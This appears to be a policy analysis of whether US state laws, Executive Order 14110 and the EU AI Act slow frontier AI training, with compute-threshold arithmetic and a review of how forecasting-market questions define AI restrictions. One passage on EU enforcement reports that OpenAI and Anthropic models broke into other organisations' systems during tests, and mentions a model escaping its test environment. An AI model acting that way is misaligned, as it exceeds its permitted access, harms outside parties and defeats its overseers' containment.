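California legislators have also considered who should do the auditing. As introduced in 2025, Assembly Bill 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and Senate Bill 813 would have given some protection in lawsuits to developers that chose to be certified by private organisations. Neither bill would have made developers wait before training. An optional certificate could still affect the pace of development if insurers or investors refused to deal with companies that lacked one.

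### A ban on development that a form can satisfy

One clause in the New York and Illinois laws looks far more restrictive than anything in the final version of SB 1047. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois law has nearly the same wording.

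The statement this clause requires covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people. The company must also pay its share of the cost of running the scheme, and renew the statement every two years in New York or every year in Illinois. Preparing the statement would probably take only a few hours, so the clause is not a slowdown policy, although someone searching state law for bans on developing frontier AI might count it as one.

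The penalty in Illinois fits this reading, since legislators who wanted to stop training runs would presumably have set a larger fine. A company that fails to file is fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

The clause could cause more delay if officials misused it. Both states let an agency decide what else the form must contain, and an agency that asked for proof that a model was safe would turn registration into something like licensing. A court would probably object, because the laws give the agencies no power to judge safety before training. The agencies must also make the form available, and if Illinois had no form ready on 1 January 2027, a very literal reader could conclude that frontier development there had become illegal.

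### Can a compliant developer start the run tomorrow?

One quick way to apply the legal-form test is to check whether a developer that has done everything in its power to comply can start its next training run tomorrow. Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, it can. It also could have under the final version of SB 1047, once it had written its protocol and had a working shutdown system. Under the version Wiener introduced, it sometimes could not have, because a developer could have taken every known precaution and still faced an unreasonable risk. During the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, it could not start a training run for any model above the threshold.

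Asking whether a compliant developer could start training tomorrow can mislead if compliance takes a long time. Suppose a law requires security that would take every company three years to build. A compliant developer could start tomorrow, but no company could comply for three years. The answer must therefore include an estimate of how long a competent company would need to comply.

It also matters whether the developer can start the run it had planned, with its intended size, date and tools. Under a waiting period, a company could begin training tomorrow, but without its newest model's help. The data-centre moratorium would let it begin on the chips it already has, but perhaps not at the size it wanted for next year. Asking only whether the company can start a training run would miss both restrictions.

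## Reporting and notification thresholds in US and EU law

Executive Order 14110 attached duties to training compute while it was in force, and the EU AI Act does so now. A developer that met its duties under the order could start a training run of any size without waiting for a regulator's response, and the same is true under the Act. Critics have described both as a drag on AI. It is harder to tell whether they slow development indirectly, through their cost, through late releases in Europe, or by making stricter rules easier to adopt.

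### What Executive Order 14110 required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order used this term for a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was very good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. A model still counted if it had safeguards against such uses. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence and demand information from companies.

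Companies had to report:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from interference
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they guarded them against theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each one had.

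The order set thresholds for Commerce to use until it wrote its own. The general threshold for models was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes and proteins. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, counting machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold is a speed, and it makes most sense next to the threshold for training runs. At 40 percent of its peak, a cluster of exactly that size performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 takes

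10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The order therefore covered sites that could complete a reportable training run in about a month. The owner of a cluster half that size would not have had to report it, but a developer who trained a model on it for 58 days would have had to report the training run. Having both duties would also have let officials compare the two sets of reports and ask why a huge cluster had no reported training runs.

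The same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes. ESM3, a 2024 protein model, used roughly ten times the threshold amount of compute. The order could therefore apply to biology companies far smaller than OpenAI, though they would only have to provide information.

The order also required Commerce to propose rules for American cloud companies. A company would have had to report when a foreign customer used its chips to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. It could still have served that customer as long as it filed the report.

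### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the developers it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system and invited comment (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would have emailed the department a list of the training runs above 10^26 operations and the large clusters they planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer.

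The proposal did not require companies to delay a training run for this exchange. Quarterly reports were due in mid-January, April, July and October. A company that decided on 20 April to start training on 1 May would not have had to report the run until 15 July, two and a half months after it began. The proposal also gave the department no power to object to what companies reported.

The proposal changed the definition of a large cluster by raising the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines share one data centre. Two linked sites, each with 60 percent of the threshold's computing power, would have fallen outside the order's definition but apparently inside the new one. The proposal also counted fine-tuning as training and left the biological models to a separate survey.

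The department estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each a year, or two months of one person's time. Companies might well have spent more on lawyers than the department assumed, but even ten times the estimate would be trivial for a developer that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

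The rule's stated purpose was closer to industrial policy than to a slowdown. The department wanted American arms makers and cybersecurity firms to be able to use the best models, and said the reports would help it decide whether to "stimulate development" of them. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities, partly to prepare for enemies using them. These explanations had to fit the Defense Production Act, so they may not include all of the department's reasons.

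In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, to the use of compute thresholds. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made the rule final.

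The order probably affected very few training runs. Commerce thought the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all" models then in use. Grok-3, the first known model above it, came out a month after the revocation. xAI presumably did much of the training while the order was in force and may have had to report it, but no public evidence suggests that reporting delayed the model.

### How the EU AI Act classifies models

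The EU rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That description is vague, so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines add that a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

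The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A model with a billion parameters passes that figure after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, but needs about 17 trillion to pass 10^23. Raising the threshold to 10^23 therefore excluded many small models.

The 10^23 indicator isn't decisive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above it may be too narrow to qualify as general-purpose, and a model below it may be general enough. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model that exceeds the figure and produces text but isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

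The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware. Developers who release a model openly can be exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

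The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk or learning that it will meet it. A 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady speed would pass 10^25 FLOP before the end of its second day. But the developer will have known the run's size since it reserved the chips, so the two weeks would normally begin, and often end, before training starts.

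When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the heavier duties apply. The Article doesn't require the provider to stop work while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission considers criteria such as the model's abilities and its reach, which is presumed under the Act to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence. This flexibility partly addresses the complaint that training compute is a crude proxy, but makes it harder for a company to know in advance which duties it will have.

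A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually avoids the developer's duties, because the guidelines impose them for the modified version only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a hospital adapting the model to its medical notes would use far less. The hospital would still have to stop this work during the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

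### No approval before training

Neither the American order nor the EU AI Act requires approval before training. The EU's general-purpose rules don't require approval before release either, although a provider must first prepare its documents and, for the largest models, a risk assessment.

| | What triggers the duties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Report planned runs, no waiting | No approval |
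| EU general-purpose model | About 10^23 FLOP and general abilities | No approval | Documents ready, no approval |
| EU model with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notify, no waiting | Risks assessed and reduced, no approval |
| EU high-risk system | What the system is for | No approval | Conformity assessment |

The Act's rules for models are separate from its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets credit, though people may confuse the two. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. EU law demands similar checks for products like lifts and toys. The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system. If these formalities are missing and the provider doesn't fix the problem,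 national authorities can take the system off the market, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*.

Conformity assessment is closer to an approval regime, particularly where an outside body has to do it, but in most cases the provider does it itself. The requirement also depends on a product's use, not the size of a training run. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a frontier model, the tool needs a conformity assessment, but the model's developer can carry on training. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, the first of them until December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that this delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

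The Commission's power to inspect models is not a licensing requirement, though press coverage can make it sound like one. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. Even if it can, the power to inspect doesn't oblige developers to wait for an inspection before releasing a model.

The provision closest to a limit on training is in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise resembles the clause that legislators removed from SB 1047. It is weakened as a limit because companies choose whether to sign, and those that do set their own criteria for acceptable risk. But a signatory that judged a risk unacceptable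 and kept training the model would struggle to convince the Commission that it had met its legal duty to reduce risks.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation (CADE, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*).

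### The Commission's powers and their first use

The general-purpose duties took effect in August 2025, with a transition until 2027 for models already on the market, but the Commission had to wait another year for the power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, more than Epoch AI's estimate of what Grok 4 cost to train. (The figures of €35 million and 7 percent that sometimes appear in news reports are for practices that the Act prohibits altogether.)

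*Article 93* gives the European Commission its power over the models themselves. The Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and a provider that ignores the request can be fined. All three measures concern the model's availability on the market. If the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU, it can also request other measures to reduce the risk. A pause in further training might conceivably be one of these, but the Article doesn't mention training.

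Under the same Article, if a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them legally binding. If OpenAI offered to stop training until it had better containment, and the Commission accepted the offer by formal decision, the voluntary pause would become a binding government measure. It would then count as an explicit slowdown, provided that OpenAI would otherwise have resumed sooner.

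By early December 2026, the known enforcement consisted of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. Most of the companies were therefore contacted about copyright and transparency, which have little to do with how fast anyone trains models.

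OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a dispute over whether the Act applies to these incidents, since it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. An unnamed Commission official argued that it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If courts accepted that view, the Commission could investigate some unreleased models. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had not established any breach or imposed a sanction, and there seems to be no public sign that it had done so by December.

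Officials have nevertheless talked about stronger measures. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Both statements are about what companies sell in Europe.

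The Commission may also struggle to use its powers often. Soares reports that its AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Trump had also accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that pressed for early enforcement, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and so far the Commission's approach appears inquisitive.

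### Compliance costs and late releases in Europe

McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, calls the EU's enforcement effort one of the most aggressive regulations the technology industry has faced. A rule can be aggressive towards an industry without slowing its research much, so rough cost estimates are useful.

If a frontier developer needed 50 full-time staff to comply with the EU rules, at €300,000 each, it would spend €15 million a year, or three or four percent of what Grok 4 cost to train. That expense is unlikely to stop a training run. The bigger loss might be the time of security engineers and safety researchers, who are hard to replace, though the leading companies would employ many of them for similar work anyway. The same staffing would be a much greater burden for a smaller company that had only just passed 10^25 FLOP.

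Late releases are the most visible evidence for critics of European regulation. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had too little information about privacy. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later, a delay it had blamed on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main worry was reportedly whether data protection law let it train on Europeans' posts.

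These cases show that European law can delay products by months. They are poor evidence about the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI, which took effect only in August 2025. The companies mostly cited other laws, although uncertainty about the coming Act may have made them more cautious.

They are also weak evidence about training, which can continue while a finished model waits for release. Google moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2, in May 2023, while Europeans were still waiting for any version of the chatbot.

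A late release does cost revenue. If the EU would bring in a fifth of a model's income, and the model stays competitive for a year, a delay of 16 weeks loses about 6 percent of that income:

0.2 × 16 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.06

Even if the developer cut its next training run by the full 6 percent, the effect would be small, because if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they make up that difference in about two weeks. This calculation leaves out any loss of investor confidence.

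METR estimates that in 2026, when Anthropic had to comply with the Act, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This makes it unlikely that the Act's duties slowed Anthropic much, but it doesn't rule out a small slowdown, because the speedup from AI's growing role in research could easily hide a delay of a few weeks.

These rules probably delay frontier training directly by at most a few weeks for each generation of models, and the American order by closer to nothing. In legal form they are ordinary regulation, and the case for calling them a de facto slowdown is weak.

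### Reporting as a step towards limits

Some people object to reporting duties because they could lead to stricter rules. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that Executive Order 14110 stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose and set a precedent for using it to regulate AI. On this view, a later president could use the same law to impose something much more restrictive than quarterly reporting. People who want limits can support reporting for a similar reason, since the order asked for information a government would need to enforce a cap on training runs, including who is training what and where the big clusters are.

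The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training" of the models involved. The department could have recommended more reporting, but the request shows that the White House was at least willing to consider rules on training itself.

Reporting requirements don't always lead to limits. US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s, but Congress has never capped how much cash a customer may deposit. California, by contrast, required large polluters to report their greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 and capped those emissions from 2013. But the 2006 law that introduced the reports had already set a limit on the state's total emissions for 2020, so it was clear from the start that the figures would be used to limit emissions.

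The AI Act contains no dormant limit on training. The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, which would change how many companies have the heavier duties. But the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to make those companies get permission before training. In the United States, the federal reporting duty could have supported a limit, but it was easy to remove, and a new president ended it on his first day in office. The state transparency laws kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but do not require companies to report planned training runs to the federal government.

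A reporting rule could still cause more delay by raising the chance of a later halt than it does through paperwork. If a national register of training runs raised the chance of a later one-year halt by three percentage points, it would add about 11 days of expected delay, more than the paperwork is likely to cause. The three points are a guess, and a register might instead make a halt less likely by reassuring officials that they would notice a dangerous project in time. If a halt did follow, it would itself be a slowdown policy, so counting the register as one too would count the same delay twice.

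## How forecasting questions have drawn the line

Anyone who forecasts limits on AI has to decide beforehand whether a reporting duty like the one in Executive Order 14110 would count. On forecasting platforms, this decision goes into a question's resolution criteria, the written rules for judging the outcome. Someone posts a question with a deadline, and others estimate the probability or bet on the answer. Manifold uses play money, Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, and Metaculus scores forecasts without betting.

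*Mantic Monday*, an Astral Codex Ten newsletter article about prediction markets, calls the resolution criteria "small print" and says that, with thousands of markets resolving every month, at least one will probably depend on an edge case. The criteria can also change a forecast substantially. One reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten's 2026 questions gave estimates from about 80 percent down to 5 percent, depending on what the judge would accept, apparently for a question about AI-made songs.

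### Restrictions, moratoria and Executive Order 14110

Manifold's question *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions* covered "large AI training runs" and had a deadline of 1 January 2025. Its background describes the 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium, but its title mentions only legal restrictions. The criteria use the word "moratorium" but accept something much weaker, either a permit requirement for large runs or penalties for anyone who carried them out "without meeting certain safety or governance requirements".

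The question resolved no on 6 January 2025, two weeks before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order met three of the four conditions: President Biden had signed it, it defined a large run as one of more than 10^26 operations, and its reporting duty had a start date.

The fourth condition, that the measure restrict large training runs, is harder to apply. A company that trained a huge model and told nobody would have trained it without meeting a governance requirement, in the ordinary sense of "governance". The order set no fines of its own, but it relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows punishment for wilfully withholding information the government demands under it. A literal reader could therefore answer yes.

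"No" is still the better answer. A company that failed to report broke a duty to give information, but its training run stayed lawful, whereas a permit system makes some runs unlawful. The author also repeatedly used the word "moratorium", which suggests something stronger than a survey. Another question on the same platform, Manifold's *Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2*, describes part of the same section of the order as a reporting requirement. But the criteria never mention reporting, so the text alone doesn't settle the answer.

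A bigger problem is that a yes would not have shown that the United States had slowed AI down. If Congress had passed the final version of SB 1047 as a federal law, the law would have met all four conditions, because a developer that started a large training run without a safety protocol could have faced penalties. But the bill was ordinary regulation, since a developer with a protocol could have trained a model of any size.

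The criteria also include 100 billion parameters as a possible definition of a large run. A restriction written this way would have covered DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters, but not Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion and took nearly eight times as much compute to train. DeepSeek-V2 uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token and took about 10^24 FLOP to train.

### Owning computers and using them

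Metaculus has mostly asked about hardware. Its 2023 question *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* covered limits on how much capacity individuals or companies may have. On 30 October 2025, forecasters gave a 0.1 percent chance of such a limit before 2026. The compute condition in a linked question, *US restricts compute before 2026?*, later resolved no.

A limit on computing capacity is different from a limit on training runs. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, completes a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months. A company limited to that cluster could therefore still train a model using more compute than any model whose training compute is publicly known. A law that capped every training run at 10^25 FLOP would have stopped frontier training even if it let companies buy as many chips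 as they liked.

The limit didn't have to concern AI either. Restrictions might also come from worries about cryptography, cryptocurrency or the environment, according to the question's background, which is reproduced in Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*. The question could therefore have resolved yes because of a federal limit on bitcoin-mining machines.

This makes the long-range version hard to interpret. Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022) stood at 41.9 percent on 23 February 2025 and 39.9 percent on 4 June 2026. If its criteria are as broad, some of that probability comes from possible limits on mining or energy use over the next quarter-century, and readers can't tell how much from a single number.

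A two-day workshop in 2023 handled this better by forecasting different measures separately. Metaculus ran it with the Future of Life Institute, and five or six people answered each question on average. Their median forecasts were:

- 15 percent for limits on compute capacity by 2027
- 15 percent for compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026
- 7 percent for compulsory chip updates that track how owners use their chips by 2028
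- 16 percent for a treaty by 2030 in which the United States and China let each other see their large training runs

The first two forecasts were equal, but the outcomes soon differed. Within months of the workshop, Biden's order required reports on large training runs, while no federal limit on computing capacity had become law by late November 2026. Someone resolving the forecasts might still not count the reporting requirement if it had to remain in force until 2026. A single question about "compute regulation" would not have shown this difference in outcomes.

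The workshop's report describes compute limits inconsistently, though. It lists limits on "compute capacity" among the hardware policies, but later describes "compute restrictions" as limits on how much compute a training run may use. Under the second description, participants gave a 10 percent chance of US restrictions by 2025, rising to 30 percent if a moderate AI catastrophe came first. It's unclear whether they were forecasting limits on chips or on training runs.

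Questions about treaties have counted agreements to monitor AI as well as agreements to limit it. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* accepts a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, and on 26 December 2024 its forecast for 2030 was 20 percent. A compute cap would count, but so might an agreement to exchange lists of large data centres. Because the question accepts both, its forecasters should put the chance of a treaty that limits AI at no more than 20 percent.

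The forecast for a newer Metaculus question, on whether the two countries will reach an agreement "to limit frontier AI development" before 2029, was 9 percent on 4 June 2026. It could be lower than the forecast for the older question because of the word "limit", the earlier deadline or political changes over 18 months, so the gap between the two doesn't measure how much less likely limits are than monitoring.

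### One list for training limits and bans on use

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the American research organisation RAND, asked about AI regulation in general. Its question, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, required a federal statute before 2026 that named AI, created binding requirements and went beyond general technology rules. Mandatory transparency standards or a ban on a particular use would have been enough. The question closed at the end of 2025 with a crowd forecast of 1 percent and resolved no.

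That question helps someone who wants to know whether Congress will regulate AI, but it could have resolved yes for either a law requiring labels on chatbots or one halting training for ten years. It also excluded executive orders and agency rules under existing law, so an executive order stopping every large training run would not have counted.

Its title and criteria differ too. The title includes laws that "authorize" regulation, while the criteria count only binding requirements. If Congress let an agency license training runs but didn't oblige it to, the law would fit the title, though it might bind nobody for years. A final clause leaves unclear cases to the organisers' view of the "spirit" of the question, so a forecaster would have had to guess that view.

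Kalshi puts training limits in the same list as bans on use. Under Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, its binding terms for a question on AI regulation, a bill that becomes law has to impose one of these restrictions on products that use large language models:

- It forbids their creation.
- It limits how developers train them, for example by restricting data or the number of parameters.
- It prevents certain uses, such as dealing with customers.
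- It restricts Americans' use of foreign products, or the sale of American ones abroad.

The question would resolve the same way for a law that kept Americans from using a Chinese chatbot as for a law that banned new frontier models. It would resolve "no" for the government's June 2026 directive against Anthropic because the directive was not a bill, even though it took a frontier model off the market.

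The price of this question is therefore poor evidence about the chance of a slowdown. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a price of 32 percent for the 2026 edition on 15 March, and ClearMarket's *AI regulation by 2027?* shows 17 percent on 3 June. The price may have fallen because traders saw less chance of a training limit, or only because they saw less chance of a bill on chatbots.

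In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. According to a note in the 2025 edition, Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, the act didn't count because it regulates publication and not the models. By the same note, a ban on creating such images with large language models would have counted, though it would have almost nothing to do with the speed of frontier AI. On 17 December 2025 the contract cost 1 cent, which implies a probability of about 1 percent.

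Polymarket's question has a narrower title but a similar list. According to the rules reproduced in Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a federal law counts if it bans the creation or release of specific models, limits training, limits use, or requires human oversight of AI systems. The oversight condition would probably cover both a law requiring a doctor to check an AI program's decisions about insurance claims and the AI Kill Switch Act, which includes a duty to maintain an off switch.

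Separate questions show how much this grouping can hide. Related questions on the page for Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* had these probabilities on 7 February 2026:

| US measure by 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting requirements | 83% |
| Testing requirements for frontier models | 82% |
| A licence to develop frontier models | 49% |

If these prices were right, a question that any of the three could satisfy should have stood at 83 percent or higher, and one that only a licence could satisfy at 49 percent. The difference of at least 34 points would come entirely from the definition. (Play-money prices can be well off, and 49 percent seems high for a licensing law.)

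### Stated aims and an unmeasured pace

Some question writers have tried to exclude ordinary regulation by making the policy's purpose a criterion. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires either a policy that "explicitly aims to" halt the training of frontier systems beyond a threshold, or limits on compute or capability that governments clearly intend as a way to prevent artificial general intelligence. Its deadline is the end of 2033, and it stood at 23 percent on 25 March 2026.

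This is the most careful of the questions about slowing AI. The rule must be binding or enforced, and a ban on a narrow use, such as autonomous weapons, doesn't count. If enforcement is in doubt, the question normally resolves as no. The United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom must all adopt the rule, unless a smaller group commits to pressing the others to comply, for example with sanctions, and credibly threatens to escalate.

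Even so, it can be hard to establish what an international agreement is for. Suppose the four powers capped training runs at 10^27 FLOP, the treaty's preamble mentioned only electricity, and the American president said the cap would stop superintelligence. Under the criteria, statements by heads of state and binding legislation carry more weight than informal remarks, but there is no rule for when a president's statement conflicts with a treaty. A treaty with a cap of 10^30 FLOP and a preamble about superintelligence could count and still affect nobody for years.

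*Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* depended even more on motive. It required legislation or executive orders "with the intent" of making it illegal to publish models with dangerous capabilities, and the goal had to be to reduce AI risk. The author promised to judge the question in the spirit in which it was written, but the criteria didn't name any document that would show what Congress or the president intended. The title also refers to development while the criteria refer to publication, so a law that banned large training runs but didn't restrict finished models might not have counted. The question resolved no on 1 January 2026. These faults probably didn't affect the result, since Congress had passed nothing close.

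A Manifold question about a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027 adds a test of effect. Two of these three things have to happen:

- At least three of the top five AI-producing countries sign an agreement to limit or pause some kinds of AI development.
- At least three of the top five AI companies publicly commit to significant slowdowns and carry them out.
- At least three of those five countries put substantial regulatory barriers in the way of rapid AI development.

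The slowdown must also be "explicitly connected to AI safety concerns" and materially change the previous pace of development. Only the third condition requires binding government measures, so an international statement and three company pauses could be enough. The three countries that sign need not include the United States or China.

The question's biggest gap is the lack of any measure of pace. A judge could use the number of new models, scores on a test, the size of training runs or METR's estimates of how long a task an AI can complete, and each might give a different answer. Because the question refers to the "previous development pace", a judge could also compare progress with the past and answer no after a treaty that had slowed AI down, because progress was still faster than before.

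A judge could also make the opposite mistake. If companies ran out of electricity just after several governments passed weak safety laws, progress would slow, and the judge might credit the laws. To resolve the question, the judge must decide whether "the AI safety community" achieved the slowdown, which means judging the cause as well as the speed.

Another Manifold question asked whether legislation would substantially slow US AI progress before 2026. On 15 December 2025, about two weeks before the deadline, traders put the probability at 7 percent, although Congress had passed no law that plausibly qualified. They may have been uncertain how the question's author would judge it, or may have stopped paying attention.

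### Five questions and six measures

The table applies five of these questions to six possible measures. The first four columns cover the case where Congress has passed the measure as a binding law before the deadline. The last covers the case where the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom have all adopted it, with inspections and penalties.

| Measure | Manifold, legal restrictions | Metaculus, compute capacity | RAND, substantive regulation | Kalshi, AI legislation | Manifold, international moratorium |
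|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report training runs above 10^26 | Unclear | No | Yes | No | No |
| Write a safety protocol before training above 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Get approval before training above 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Six-month halt to training above 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on how many AI chips a company may own | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
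| Ban on chatbots that give medical advice | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

As with Executive Order 14110, reporting is unclear in the first column because a judge could treat it as a "governance requirement". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes reporting, evaluation and incident monitoring as the usual consequences of crossing a compute threshold in American and European initiatives, so question writers could have expected this case.

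Kalshi's two unclear answers depend on the phrase "limits on how they're trained". Kalshi's examples of such limits, less data and fewer parameters, change the training itself. A required protocol or approval comes before training, and a developer that has it may then train the model however it likes. But a judge could reasonably call either requirement a limit, since a developer that doesn't meet it may not train at all.

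It is also unclear whether an approval regime would count under the international moratorium question. The question lists licensing as a way to enforce a moratorium, which suggests that licensing isn't a moratorium in itself. But if the licensing authority would refuse every system close to artificial general intelligence, the licensing rule would work as the kind of limit the question describes.

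A limit on chips regulates equipment, so it might not meet RAND's requirement that a law regulate "artificial intelligence systems, models, or development". It would count under the moratorium question only if governments clearly intended it to prevent artificial general intelligence, and the table lists no aim.

The fourth row describes the clearest slowdown policy of the six, but it doesn't count under the Metaculus question because companies could keep all their computers during the halt. The policy in the last row doesn't directly affect frontier training, yet it counts under both the RAND and Kalshi questions. If Congress enacted Amodei's waiting period, it would probably count under the Kalshi question as a limit on use, because using an old model to help build a new one is an application of the old model.

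### Signed, enacted or in force

Question writers often don't specify whether a measure counts when it is announced, becomes law or takes effect, and these dates can fall in different years. New York's RAISE Act, for example, became law in December 2025 but takes effect in January 2027, so a question about whether New York would "have" a frontier AI law by the end of 2026 could resolve either way.

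The Manifold question on large training runs explicitly counts a commitment even if the government hasn't implemented or enforced it. A president could have met that standard by ordering an agency to create a permit system, even if the agency never did. This could realistically happen, since the permanent reporting rule that followed Biden's order was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order.

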